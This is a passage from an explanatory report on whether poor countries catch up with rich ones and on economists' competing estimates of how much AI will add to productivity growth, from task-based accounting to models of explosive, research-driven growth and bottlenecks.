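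By 2005 the product was close to zero. The paper gives 0.197 × 0.340 = 0.067 for the same 124 countries, while the tutorial gives 0.216 × 0.183 = 0.040 because it uses all 147 countries with data for 2005. With either figure, controlling for democracy no longer changed the convergence estimate much.

Kremer and colleagues conclude that δ generally stayed stable while λ shrank. Richer countries were still more democratic, better governed and better educated, but most of these advantages no longer predicted faster growth. Democracy fits this pattern only partly, because both of its slopes fell by about 60 per cent in the paper's figures.

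### An out-of-sample test for growth regressions

The second slope, λ, is the coefficient from a growth regression, so the comparison also tests the 1990s regressions on data that was unavailable when they were run. The table shows the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation higher value of each characteristic, controlling only for income.

| Characteristic | 1985–95 | 2005–15 |
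|---|---|---|
| Population growth | −0.64 | −0.66 |
| Years of schooling | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Investment | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Democracy score | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Political rights | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| Civil liberties | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Credit to the private sector | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Inflation | −0.08 | −1.12 |

The links between economic growth and the characteristics that matter in Solow's model (population growth, schooling and investment) remained stable. For policies and political institutions, the 1985 growth coefficients were almost no help in predicting those for 2005, with an R-squared of 0.06. The R-squared for the Solow characteristics was 0.95, but that comes from a line through only three points, and the link between investment and growth was not statistically significant in the earlier decade.

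Inflation is the exception, because its coefficient grew. But that coefficient is scaled by the spread of inflation rates in 1985, and governments had since brought inflation down almost everywhere.

Kremer and colleagues offer several explanations for the shrinking coefficients but cannot choose between them. The regressions of the 1990s may have fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Policies may matter a lot when they are terrible but little otherwise, which would fit Easterly's finding that the apparent effects came from extreme cases. Or democracy and sound policy may have been correlated in the past, but not now, with advantages that economists could not measure.

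They acknowledge that this story does not explain why incomes were not converging in the two decades before 1985, when policies and institutions already were, though more slowly.

Conditional convergence showed no clear trend. After controlling for eleven characteristics, β was −0.82 for 1985–95 and −1.14 for 2005–15, although the set of countries was larger in the later decade. The economists of the 1990s were therefore right about this relationship. But to forecast growth with it, they would have had to predict that poor countries would reduce inflation, cut tariffs and hold elections. Income alone explained only 3 per cent of the differences in growth between countries in the first decade and 21 per cent in the second, so even after the reversal most of those differences had to be forecast from something else.

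### The critics

Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect is the lowest in Cunningham's table, is also a leading critic of the 2021 findings. Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, argue that the regressions leave out lasting differences between countries. If Switzerland and Chad are both at their steady states and grow equally fast, the test gives a β of zero, even if each country would quickly return to its own level after a boom or a slump. When they gave each country its own constant in the equation (a country fixed effect), 88 per cent of countries showed convergence, and the rate had no clear trend across decades.

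They also found no sign that democracy had come to matter less. A lasting move to democracy raised income per head by about 20 per cent after 25 years, and the estimated effect was, if anything, growing. Even without fixed effects, the coefficient on democracy rose and fell in cycles, so the result of comparing 1985 with 2005 depends on the choice of those years.

Kremer and colleagues reply that fixed effects remove the differences between countries that they want to study. With the constants in place, β measures whether a country returns to its own usual income, and the gap between Switzerland and Chad could last forever. They first claimed that the constants were unstable, but withdrew this after Acemoglu and Molina showed a correlation above 0.95 between the constants for one decade and the next. The constants have nevertheless moved closer together since 1990, which is also a form of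 convergence. Barro (2014), in *Convergence and Modernization*, likewise considers the fixed-effects rate misleading, and puts conditional convergence since 1960 much lower, at around 1.7 per cent a year.

Pesaran and Smith reject both approaches, because fixed effects still assume that every country has the same long-run growth rate. When they let countries follow their own trends, the effect of democracy became smaller and statistically insignificant. In ordinary regressions for 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they found a catch-up rate of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent a year and concluded there was little evidence of convergence across countries. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 0.4 per cent is within that range, though it covers a shorter period. The two groups disagree partly about whether such a slow process counts as catching up.

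The answer also depends on the starting date. A 2020 survey by Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou concluded that poor countries as a group had not caught up. They measured growth from a fixed date, 1960, so the decades of divergence offset the recent gains. Kremer and colleagues used a moving ten-year window, which shows changes sooner but makes a temporary boom look permanent.

Convergence between countries also doesn't necessarily help the poorest people. Rohini Pande and Nils Enevoldsen point out in *Growing Pains?* that it coincided with rising inequality within countries.

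### A lost decade

The World Bank's June 2026 *Global Economic Prospects* reported that catch-up had stalled in many developing economies, and that those outside China and India were on course for "nearly a decade of lost convergence" with rich countries. It attributed this to a series of shocks since 2019, including the energy crisis that followed conflict in the Middle East and disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

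This does not directly contradict the 2021 studies. Their data end in 2017 and 2019, and they count every country equally, so Togo matters as much as Brazil. The World Bank divided the total output of all developing economies except China and India by their total population, then compared the result with income per head in rich countries. Large economies dominate that figure, so many small ones could be catching up even if the group as a whole is not. The lost decade is also partly a forecast, since it depends on growth up to 2028. But the World Bank's measure is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know how quickly most people in poor countries are approaching rich-country incomes, because it gives larger countries more weight.

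Patel and colleagues had warned in 2018 that convergence might not last, citing a backlash against globalisation, climate change, the decline of light manufacturing as a route out of poverty, and low levels of education. Kremer and colleagues also warned against extending the trend they had found into the future, and included pandemics among the threats.

### True of its period

"Poor countries do not catch up" was a stylised fact, which is economists' term for a broad pattern that theories should explain. It described the data from 1960 to 1990 accurately. A forecaster who relied on it in 2000 would have expected a country with a tenth of another's income to grow no faster than the richer one. Such a country grew an estimated 1.5 percentage points a year faster on average in the 2000s, which over ten years adds up to 16 per cent more income than if it had only kept pace. The error would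 have gone in the same direction for most poor countries, so averaging over many of them would not have removed it. A forecaster who relied on the new pattern in 2017 would have expected a similar country to grow almost 1.8 points a year faster, and may have overestimated how fast it would catch up.

The answer kept changing partly because the evidence arrives late. A test of convergence needs at least ten years of growth data, and by the time economists have it, the conditions that produced the pattern may have changed. Pritchett published his account of divergence in 1997, just as the divergence was ending, and the papers announcing convergence appeared in 2021, after the stall that the World Bank describes had begun.

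A longer record only partly protects a forecast against a change in trend. Many forecasts of AI's effect start from another stylised fact, the steady growth of about 2 per cent a year at the technological frontier. That growth has lasted roughly 150 years, much longer than the thirty years of data behind the failure to find convergence in the 1990s. But the gap between the richest and poorest countries had widened for at least 120 years before poor countries began to catch up.

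## Estimating AI's effect by adding up tasks

To predict how much AI will add to the 2 per cent growth trend at the frontier, economists usually divide the economy into work tasks, estimate how much cheaper AI will make some of them, and add up the savings. The method needs no record of how AI affected growth in the past, which is an advantage with a new technology. But its answer depends on three or four numbers that the economist chooses, and unlike the results of a growth regression, it doesn't have to fit past data.

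### From tasks to GDP

The method starts with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. Researchers rate each task for exposure, meaning whether AI could perform it or speed it up a great deal. Automating some exposed tasks would cost more than it saved, so economists estimate what share firms will find worth automating within ten years. They then estimate how much AI will save on those tasks and multiply that saving by the tasks' share of GDP to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

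Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the following inputs for the United States:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up about 20 per cent of GDP.
- Firms will find AI profitable in 23 per cent of these tasks within ten years, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or about 4.6 per cent of GDP.
- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of an affected task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 per cent.
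- TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and the result. Hard tasks, such as hiring the right person or diagnosing a cough, lack both. After he allowed for smaller savings on hard tasks, his estimate fell below 0.53 per cent.

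Weighting each task by its share of GDP keeps the total small. AI Frontiers notes that copywriters, whose work AI can already do fluently, make up about 0.17 per cent of American workers. Even if AI wrote all their copy for nothing, the economy would save less than 0.2 per cent of GDP.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small improvement in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of GDP. If accounting is 2 per cent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by a tenth, the economy gains 0.2 per cent. An economist can calculate this without knowing whether firms then buy more accounting or move their accountants to other work. In a competitive economy, firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere adds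 almost nothing to the direct saving.

Multiplying a cost saving by the affected share of the economy is reliable only for small changes. Suppose a fifth of the economy becomes ten times as productive, so its costs fall by 90 per cent. Multiplying by its share gives a saving of 18 per cent, enough for 22 per cent more output. That figure is right only if buyers always want the two parts of the economy in fixed proportions. Otherwise the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another.

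| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if a fifth of the economy becomes 10% more productive | Output gain if it becomes ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 34% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 58% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 180% |

The elasticity hardly matters for the small improvement, but for the large one the gain can be eight times as big at one elasticity as at another. Acemoglu's saving of 14 per cent on less than a twentieth of the economy is small enough for the theorem to give a good approximation, so his critics mostly object to what he left out.

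Adding up tasks leaves out anything that does not exist yet, since a new product has no share of today's GDP. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu dismissed two effects without good evidence. AI may create new tasks for people, as computers created programming, and it may improve machines in tasks that people no longer do, for example by replacing expensive quality-control equipment with cheap cameras. Acemoglu has since asked where the new tasks will come from and told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet". That uncertainty is a reason not to estimate their effect, but leaving them out of the total treats the effect as zero.

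The method also misses gains from reorganising a firm. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives the example of electricity in factories. At first, owners kept the old layout, in which a central shaft drove similar machines placed side by side. The large gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology's invention, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work. An economist adding up tasks in 1900 would have counted the saving on power but not the later gains from the assembly line.

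Aghion and Bunel therefore also made an estimate that doesn't use tasks and instead assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War to 3.1 per cent in 1921–32, as electricity spread. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent when firms took up computers and the internet. On that basis AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This method includes the effects of reorganisation and new products, but it also credits the technology with everything else that affected productivity growth in those years. The reference class, meaning the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one, is also small, with only two technologies, both of which succeeded.

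### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel also used Acemoglu's formula with their own inputs. They took the labour share of 57 per cent from an early draft of his paper, which gives a starting figure of 0.7 per cent instead of 0.66. Each row of the table changes one more input.

| | Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Labour share | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
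| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Higher exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 2.1% |
| More tasks worth automating | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 4.6% |
| Larger savings | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

The last row is 0.68 points a year, 9.7 times Acemoglu's figure. The three inputs changed by factors of only 3, 2.2 and 1.5, but they multiply. Aghion and Bunel also calculated the result with every input at the bottom of its plausible range, which gave 0.07 points a year, and at the top, which gave 1.24.

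Aghion and Bunel's strongest objection is to the 23 per cent figure, which comes from a study of computer vision, the automatic analysis of images, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. The figure describes what was profitable at the prices of the time, so they point out that using it for the next decade assumes AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs kept falling by 22 per cent a year, as they had recently, the profitable share would reach about 50 per cent in ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 per cent.

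Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 per cent is weaker. It comes from researchers who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks themselves, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share would be similar when measured in GDP. A broad definition of exposure also includes tasks where AI helps only a little, so applying the savings from trials on tasks that suit AI well to all exposed tasks probably overstates the gain.

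The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept the 23 per cent but put exposure at about 40 per cent of GDP. With those figures, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 1.4 per cent over ten years. The group's own projection, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), is 1.5 per cent by 2035. The two results are close partly by luck, because the group also assumed that adoption would build up gradually and that savings would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. It projects that AI will contribute most in 2032, when it adds 0.2 points to growth. The contribution then fades, leaving TFP 3.7 per cent higher by 2075, which is a level effect.

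In *Miracle or Myth*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) replaced the 23 per cent with a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI, and assumed savings of 30 per cent. They also calculated how gains in one industry affect others. Cheaper legal services lower costs for every firm that buys them, which adds to the total. But if customers don't want much more of what AI makes cheap, spending shifts to industries that AI hardly improves, which reduces the total. A later version raised their main estimate from 0.25–0.6 to 0.3–0.9 points of TFP a year, according to the abstract reproduced in *奇跡か伝説か* on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025).

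Acemoglu applied the savings to labour costs only. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, applied theirs to the whole cost of a task, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. That change alone would raise the result of Acemoglu's formula by about three quarters.

Goldman Sachs published its estimate a year before Acemoglu's first draft and did not use his formula. Its economists judged that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, which make up as much as a quarter of current work. If AI did a quarter of all work at no cost, Acemoglu's formula would give 0.25 × 0.57, or 14 per cent. That is close to the 15 per cent rise in productivity that Goldman Sachs expects over ten years. But those ten years begin only after businesses have widely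 adopted AI, and past technologies took about twenty years from the breakthrough to reach that point. The forecast of 1.5 points a year may therefore not apply to the coming decade.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same accounting framework as Acemoglu to records of what people do with Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) reports the result as 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.1 points when restated as labour productivity, so reaching even 0.7 takes a factor of about 7. No single input could explain the difference, since raising the savings from 27 to 100 per cent would multiply Acemoglu's result by 3.7, and raising exposure to 100 per cent by 5.

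The table gives the estimates as extra percentage points of yearly growth in American labour productivity. One point of TFP growth counts as about 1.5 points of labour productivity growth.

| Estimate | Main difference from Acemoglu | As published, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | – | 0.07 (TFP) | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Twice the exposure | 0.15 (TFP) | 0.2 |
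| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Forecast of adoption replaces the 23% | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Savings on capital as well as labour | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Three higher inputs | 0.68 (TFP) | 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI could do up to a quarter of work | 1.5 (labour productivity) | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | Records of Claude's use | 0.7–1.8 (labour productivity) | 0.7–1.8 |

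The Congressional Budget Office's estimate is near the bottom of this range. In February 2026 it projected that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

### Where the inputs come from

The 20 per cent exposure figure comes from a study led by OpenAI researchers, in which people and the language model GPT-4 rated O*NET tasks as exposed if they judged that AI could at least halve the time needed. These ratings were made without timing any workers, and they are hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent saving. If they were right, AI should save at least 50 per cent of the time on exposed tasks. Acemoglu preferred the smaller figure because it came from experiments.

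The ratings depend heavily on what software the raters assume is built on the model. In the 2025 OECD estimate, about half of the tasks in fields such as finance, publishing and software are exposed to 2023 language models on their own. Additional software built on those models raises the share to about 80 per cent. In farming, mining and construction, it raises the share from about 10 to about 30 per cent.

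Records of actual use, like Anthropic's, are better evidence that AI can help with a task, but they have biases too. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the records cannot show how many firms never use it. Anthropic also sells the product whose effect it is estimating.

The evidence on savings comes from a few trials published in 2023. In one, customer-service workers with an AI assistant became 14 per cent more productive in the first month and about 25 per cent more productive after three. In another, ChatGPT made professionals about 40 per cent more productive at writing tasks. In a third, programmers using AI were 56 per cent more productive. Acemoglu averaged the 14 and the 40 to get 27 per cent, leaving out the programmers because he considered their task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel used the 25 instead of the 14 and included the programmers, which gave them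 an average of 40 per cent. Both savings figures in the table of inputs therefore come from these three trials.

All three trials measured how fast people did work that AI was already good at. A firm gains less if its workers do not use the time they save productively, or if someone has to check the AI's output. It could gain more if workers learn to use the tools better, as the customer-service workers did.

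Adoption figures vary with the survey question. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that, according to US Census Bureau data, fewer than 10 per cent of firms in most industries use AI. A European Central Bank paper summarised by Cunningham found that 75 per cent of large firms in the euro area used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. The OECD economists counted only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, so a manager's occasional use of a chatbot to draft an email would not count.

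The projection of adoption to 2034 is based on earlier technologies, which spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. About 30 per cent of American firms will use AI in this way by 2034 if it spreads as electricity did, and about 60 per cent if it spreads as mobile phones did. The scenarios give a fair idea of what has happened before, but the choice among them is a guess, and that choice alone can double the result.

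The estimates also share many inputs. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and a group of IMF economists all used the 23 per cent figure from computer vision. Acemoglu and the OECD both relied on the ratings of the OpenAI study. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points from earlier forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's. If one of these inputs is wrong, several forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Many of the forecasts are below one point a year, but their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Similarly, the wide use of the financing gap formula did not make its capital-output ratio correct.

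### Fixed capabilities

Three of the four inputs in Acemoglu's formula, all except labour's share of costs, depend on how capable and how cheap AI is. The exposure ratings describe the language models of 2023, the trials used tools from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 per cent reflects the costs of that time. Using these numbers for the following ten years assumes that AI's capabilities and costs will not change.

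Such an estimate is a conditional forecast of what AI would add if it stopped improving. The 2023 trial of programmers tested help with one short task, but by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If better models raised exposure, the share worth automating and the savings by half each, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent would become 2.2 per cent. If all three doubled, it would become 5.3 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year. The groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so few informed people would assume that AI will stop improving.

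The OECD's scenarios with additional software relax the assumption of fixed AI capabilities a little, but they still use AI models from 2023. The Penn Wharton Budget Model group warns that developments in AI could change its estimates significantly. Aghion and Bunel allow for cheaper computing, but not for AI becoming able to do new tasks.

Ignoring improvements is easiest to justify over a short period. Acemoglu set the horizon at ten years and left out gains from better science because they may not arrive in that time. Most of electricity's benefits came decades after its invention, which supports this choice. The IMF economists limited their estimate for Europe to five years because the method cannot capture longer-term transformation. The Census Bureau's low figures are consistent with Acemoglu's later argument that firms are slow to adopt AI agents.

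*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the paper it discusses would be misleading, though literally correct, if many of the gains came in years ten to fifteen. A government deciding on pensions, for example, would want to know about those years.

Slow adoption also only partly justifies assuming fixed capabilities. It limits how many firms use AI by 2034, but a firm that starts in 2031 will buy the AI of 2031. Its savings will depend on what that AI can do, and the trials of 2023 are weak evidence of that. A forecaster who believes that firms adopt slowly should lower the adoption figure but still allow the savings to grow.

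This method limits the predicted gain, however capable AI becomes. If every task is exposed, every firm finds AI worth using and AI does the work for free, costs fall by labour's 57 per cent share, so the same inputs produce 1/0.43, or 2.3 times as much. Spread over ten years, that is an extra 8.8 per cent a year, about half of the 18 per cent in Korinek and Suh's simulation. Higher forecasts have to include effects beyond savings on today's tasks, such as AI workers that firms can build in any number, or AI that speeds up research.

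## Models in which AI speeds up research

Savings on today's tasks can together raise output by a factor of about 2.3 at most, and only once. The models that predict growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year remove this limit by assuming that machines replace people both in making goods and in finding new ideas. Extra output then buys more machines and more research, which raise output again.

### How growth can feed on itself

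If machines can do all the work, diminishing returns disappear and doubling the machines doubles output, as in the AK models. Suppose an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its machines to wear each year, and has machines worth two and a half years of output. Each unit of machinery then produces 0.4 units of output a year, so machines and output both grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11 per cent. A second doubling raises it to 27 per cent.

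The better technology has to come from research. Growth economists describe this with an idea-production equation:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and q is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the number of new ideas, and if it is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ shows how past discoveries affect new ones. It is negative if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

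Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, q × R^λ / A^(1−φ). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and φ at −2, using a 2020 study of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The growth rate is then q × R / A³, so each time technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research. If only people can do research, growth eventually depends on how fast the number of researchers rises.

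If an economy can buy research from machines, its research budget can rise with its output. Better technology raises output directly, and some of the extra output can be spent on more machines, which raise output further. When technology doubles, output therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−m)), where m is the machines' share of production. With a share of one third, output rises 2.8-fold, far less than the eightfold increase in research needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. With a share of two thirds, output rises exactly eightfold, and with a larger share, growth speeds up without limit.

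Φ measures the strength of this loop. If output rises by 1 per cent and the economy spends the usual share of the gain on machines and research, output eventually rises by a further Φ per cent. In this simple case, Φ is λ/(1−φ) divided by 1 − m, or one third divided by 1 − m. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is stronger than the last. If Φ is below 1, each round is weaker, and growth per head settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which the table takes to be 1 per cent a year.

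| Machines' share of production | Φ | Long-run growth per head |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.50 | 1% a year |
| One half | 0.67 | 2% a year |
| 60 per cent | 0.83 | 5% a year |
| 65 per cent | 0.95 | 20% a year |
| Two thirds or more | 1 or more | No limit |

Near the threshold, a small change in one input moves the forecast from ordinary to unprecedented growth. The economy may also take many decades to reach its long-run growth rate, so the table is of little use for predicting the next ten years.

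Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a version of this argument in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, although bottlenecks may prevent this. Davidson's 2021 report also explored the possibility. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave three reasons why growth might speed up about tenfold: AI workers can multiply in a way human workers cannot, their number could rise very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a large jump in output. They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and scarce land and energy, and found that none decisively ruled out explosive growth. However, they thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

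Epoch AI's *GATE* combines the research loop with a model of how AI improves as developers use more computing power. It also includes the costs of changing investment quickly, which slow the build-up of machines. Users can adjust the parameters and see how the forecast changes.

### Bottlenecks

The table above assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines' work and people's work is 1. A lower elasticity weakens the loop a great deal. Economists usually show this with a constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs of equal weight, X and Z, it is

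output = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/X + 0.5/Z). With one unit of each input, output is 1. If AI makes X a thousand times more plentiful and Z stays the same, output is 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or 1.998. Output only about doubles because Z now limits it, and even an infinite supply of X would not raise it above 2.

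| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input becomes 1,000 times more plentiful |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as high |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times as high |
| 1 | 32 times as high |
| 2 | 266 times as high |

Jones and Tonetti call the scarce inputs "weak links". They calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, in unlimited quantity at no cost. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, GDP would rise by about 19 per cent. At 0.5 it would rise by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

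Their best evidence for a low elasticity is the history of computing. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. Computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Conversable Economist (2026), discussing a related essay by Jones, adds that American growth stayed near its usual 2 per cent a year throughout.

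The weakness of this evidence is that the computers of those decades could do only certain kinds of work. When the price of calculation fell, computers still could not do nursing or negotiation. An AI system that could learn most jobs could take over the tasks that limit output, so Z in the formula would no longer be fixed.

### The weak-link forecast

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when that becomes cheaper than paying a person. Output finances research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research.

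To choose the model's parameters, they first measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The calculation implies that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth would have been 87 per cent lower.

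Their first forecast assumes that AI continues this pattern. In the January 2026 version, output per head is only 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040, twenty years after the simulation starts. The second forecast assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The results changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the model, and Jones presented newer numbers in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

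| Version | Output above old trend in 2040, if AI continues past patterns | The same, in 2060 | Growth in 2040, if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | nearly 10% a year |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% a year |

Both forecasts use the same equations, the same elasticity of 0.3 and the same returns to research. They differ mainly in how fast machines improve, but the first gives a change that few people would notice by 2040 and the second gives growth at the peak East Asian rate. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. In the second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can have infinite income, so this result only shows that the model no longer describes a real economy by that point.

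Long-run growth in the model is sensitive to Φ because Φ is very close to 1. A Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, while 0.90 gives 9 per cent and 0.97 gives 32 per cent. With a Φ of 0.95, growth rises so slowly that it is still below 3 per cent in 2060. This slow start depends less on the model's assumptions. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that people would always do 3 per cent of tasks, or that machines would eventually do everything, the forecasts based on past patterns stayed almost the same for the first 75 years.

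After that, the tasks that machines never learn limit output. If people always did 5 per cent of tasks and machines did an unlimited amount of the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

### Objections to the forecast

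*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model treats all ideas as one stock, so a better AI model and a better tractor count as the same kind of progress, and it cannot represent AI that mainly improves AI. The post also questions whether λ and φ will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ. In the simple model, raising φ from −2 to −1 lowers the share of production that machines must account for to produce explosive growth from two thirds to one half.

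The post also objects that researchers would concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, whereas in the model new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern. But firms have always had a reason to focus on those tasks, and the past data already include the results. The post further suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number would grow with investment in AI. The model already lets machines replace people at any task, so digital workers would change its results only if they took over the remaining tasks sooner or multiplied faster than other machines.

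Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, objects mainly to Jones and Tonetti's timing. It expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas it reads their numbers as implying the 2040s or later. It accepts that bottlenecks such as energy will remain, but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. On these assumptions, it expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

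The blog points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a good reason to doubt that automation will continue at its past pace. The evidence for a much faster pace is weaker, because it comes mainly from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer. The blog asserts without evidence that the trend extends to physical work.

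### Five numbers and where they come from

Models of this kind disagree mainly because they use different values for a few numbers. The table gives Jones and Tonetti's values.

| Number | Value | Evidence | How far the forecast extends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | Studies of how firms substitute machines for workers | To tasks that become almost free |
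| Returns to research, λ/(1−φ) | 1/3 | American research since the 1930s | From human researchers to AI |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | Private business, 1950–2023, or the computer industry, 1987–2017 | To the whole economy, for decades |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year | 1.7% at the start | ChatGPT's judgements, 1950–2023 | To AI that can learn many kinds of work |
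| Share of tasks that machines never learn | 3%, none, or full automation | None | To the end of automation |

A review of many studies puts the average estimate of the elasticity at 0.3, while two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All of these estimates measure substitution between machines and workers in general, which includes the effect of firms automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as upper limits on substitution between tasks. But the studies cover economies in which machines gradually became cheaper, and nobody has observed what happens when a third of all work costs almost nothing. In the example of cognitive work, which assumes a change of that size, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 19 per cent to more than 200 per cent.

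Economists estimate the returns to research by comparing growth in research effort with growth in productivity over many decades. During those decades, people did the research and research effort grew gradually. These estimates may not apply if AI multiplies research effort a hundredfold within a few years, since even a hundred times as many researchers might have to wait for the same experiments.

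The automation rate is the least certain of the measured numbers. In January, Jones and Tonetti warned that relying on ChatGPT to estimate it was the main weakness in their results. In their March version, halving ChatGPT's estimate cuts the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Changing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 instead gives a gap of 2.2 points, and changing it to 0.5 gives 6.2. Even without such changes, the estimated minimum across sectors fell from 5 points to about 3 between the January and March versions.

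Data on past automation cannot determine the last number in the table, because the tasks people still do may be impossible to automate or just not automated yet. Jones and Tonetti chose three values to show the range of possible outcomes. For forecasts up to 2040, the speed of automation matters more than this number.

### What AI has done for AI research

The models assume that AI can do research, and by late 2026 researchers could test part of this assumption inside AI companies. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The institute adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

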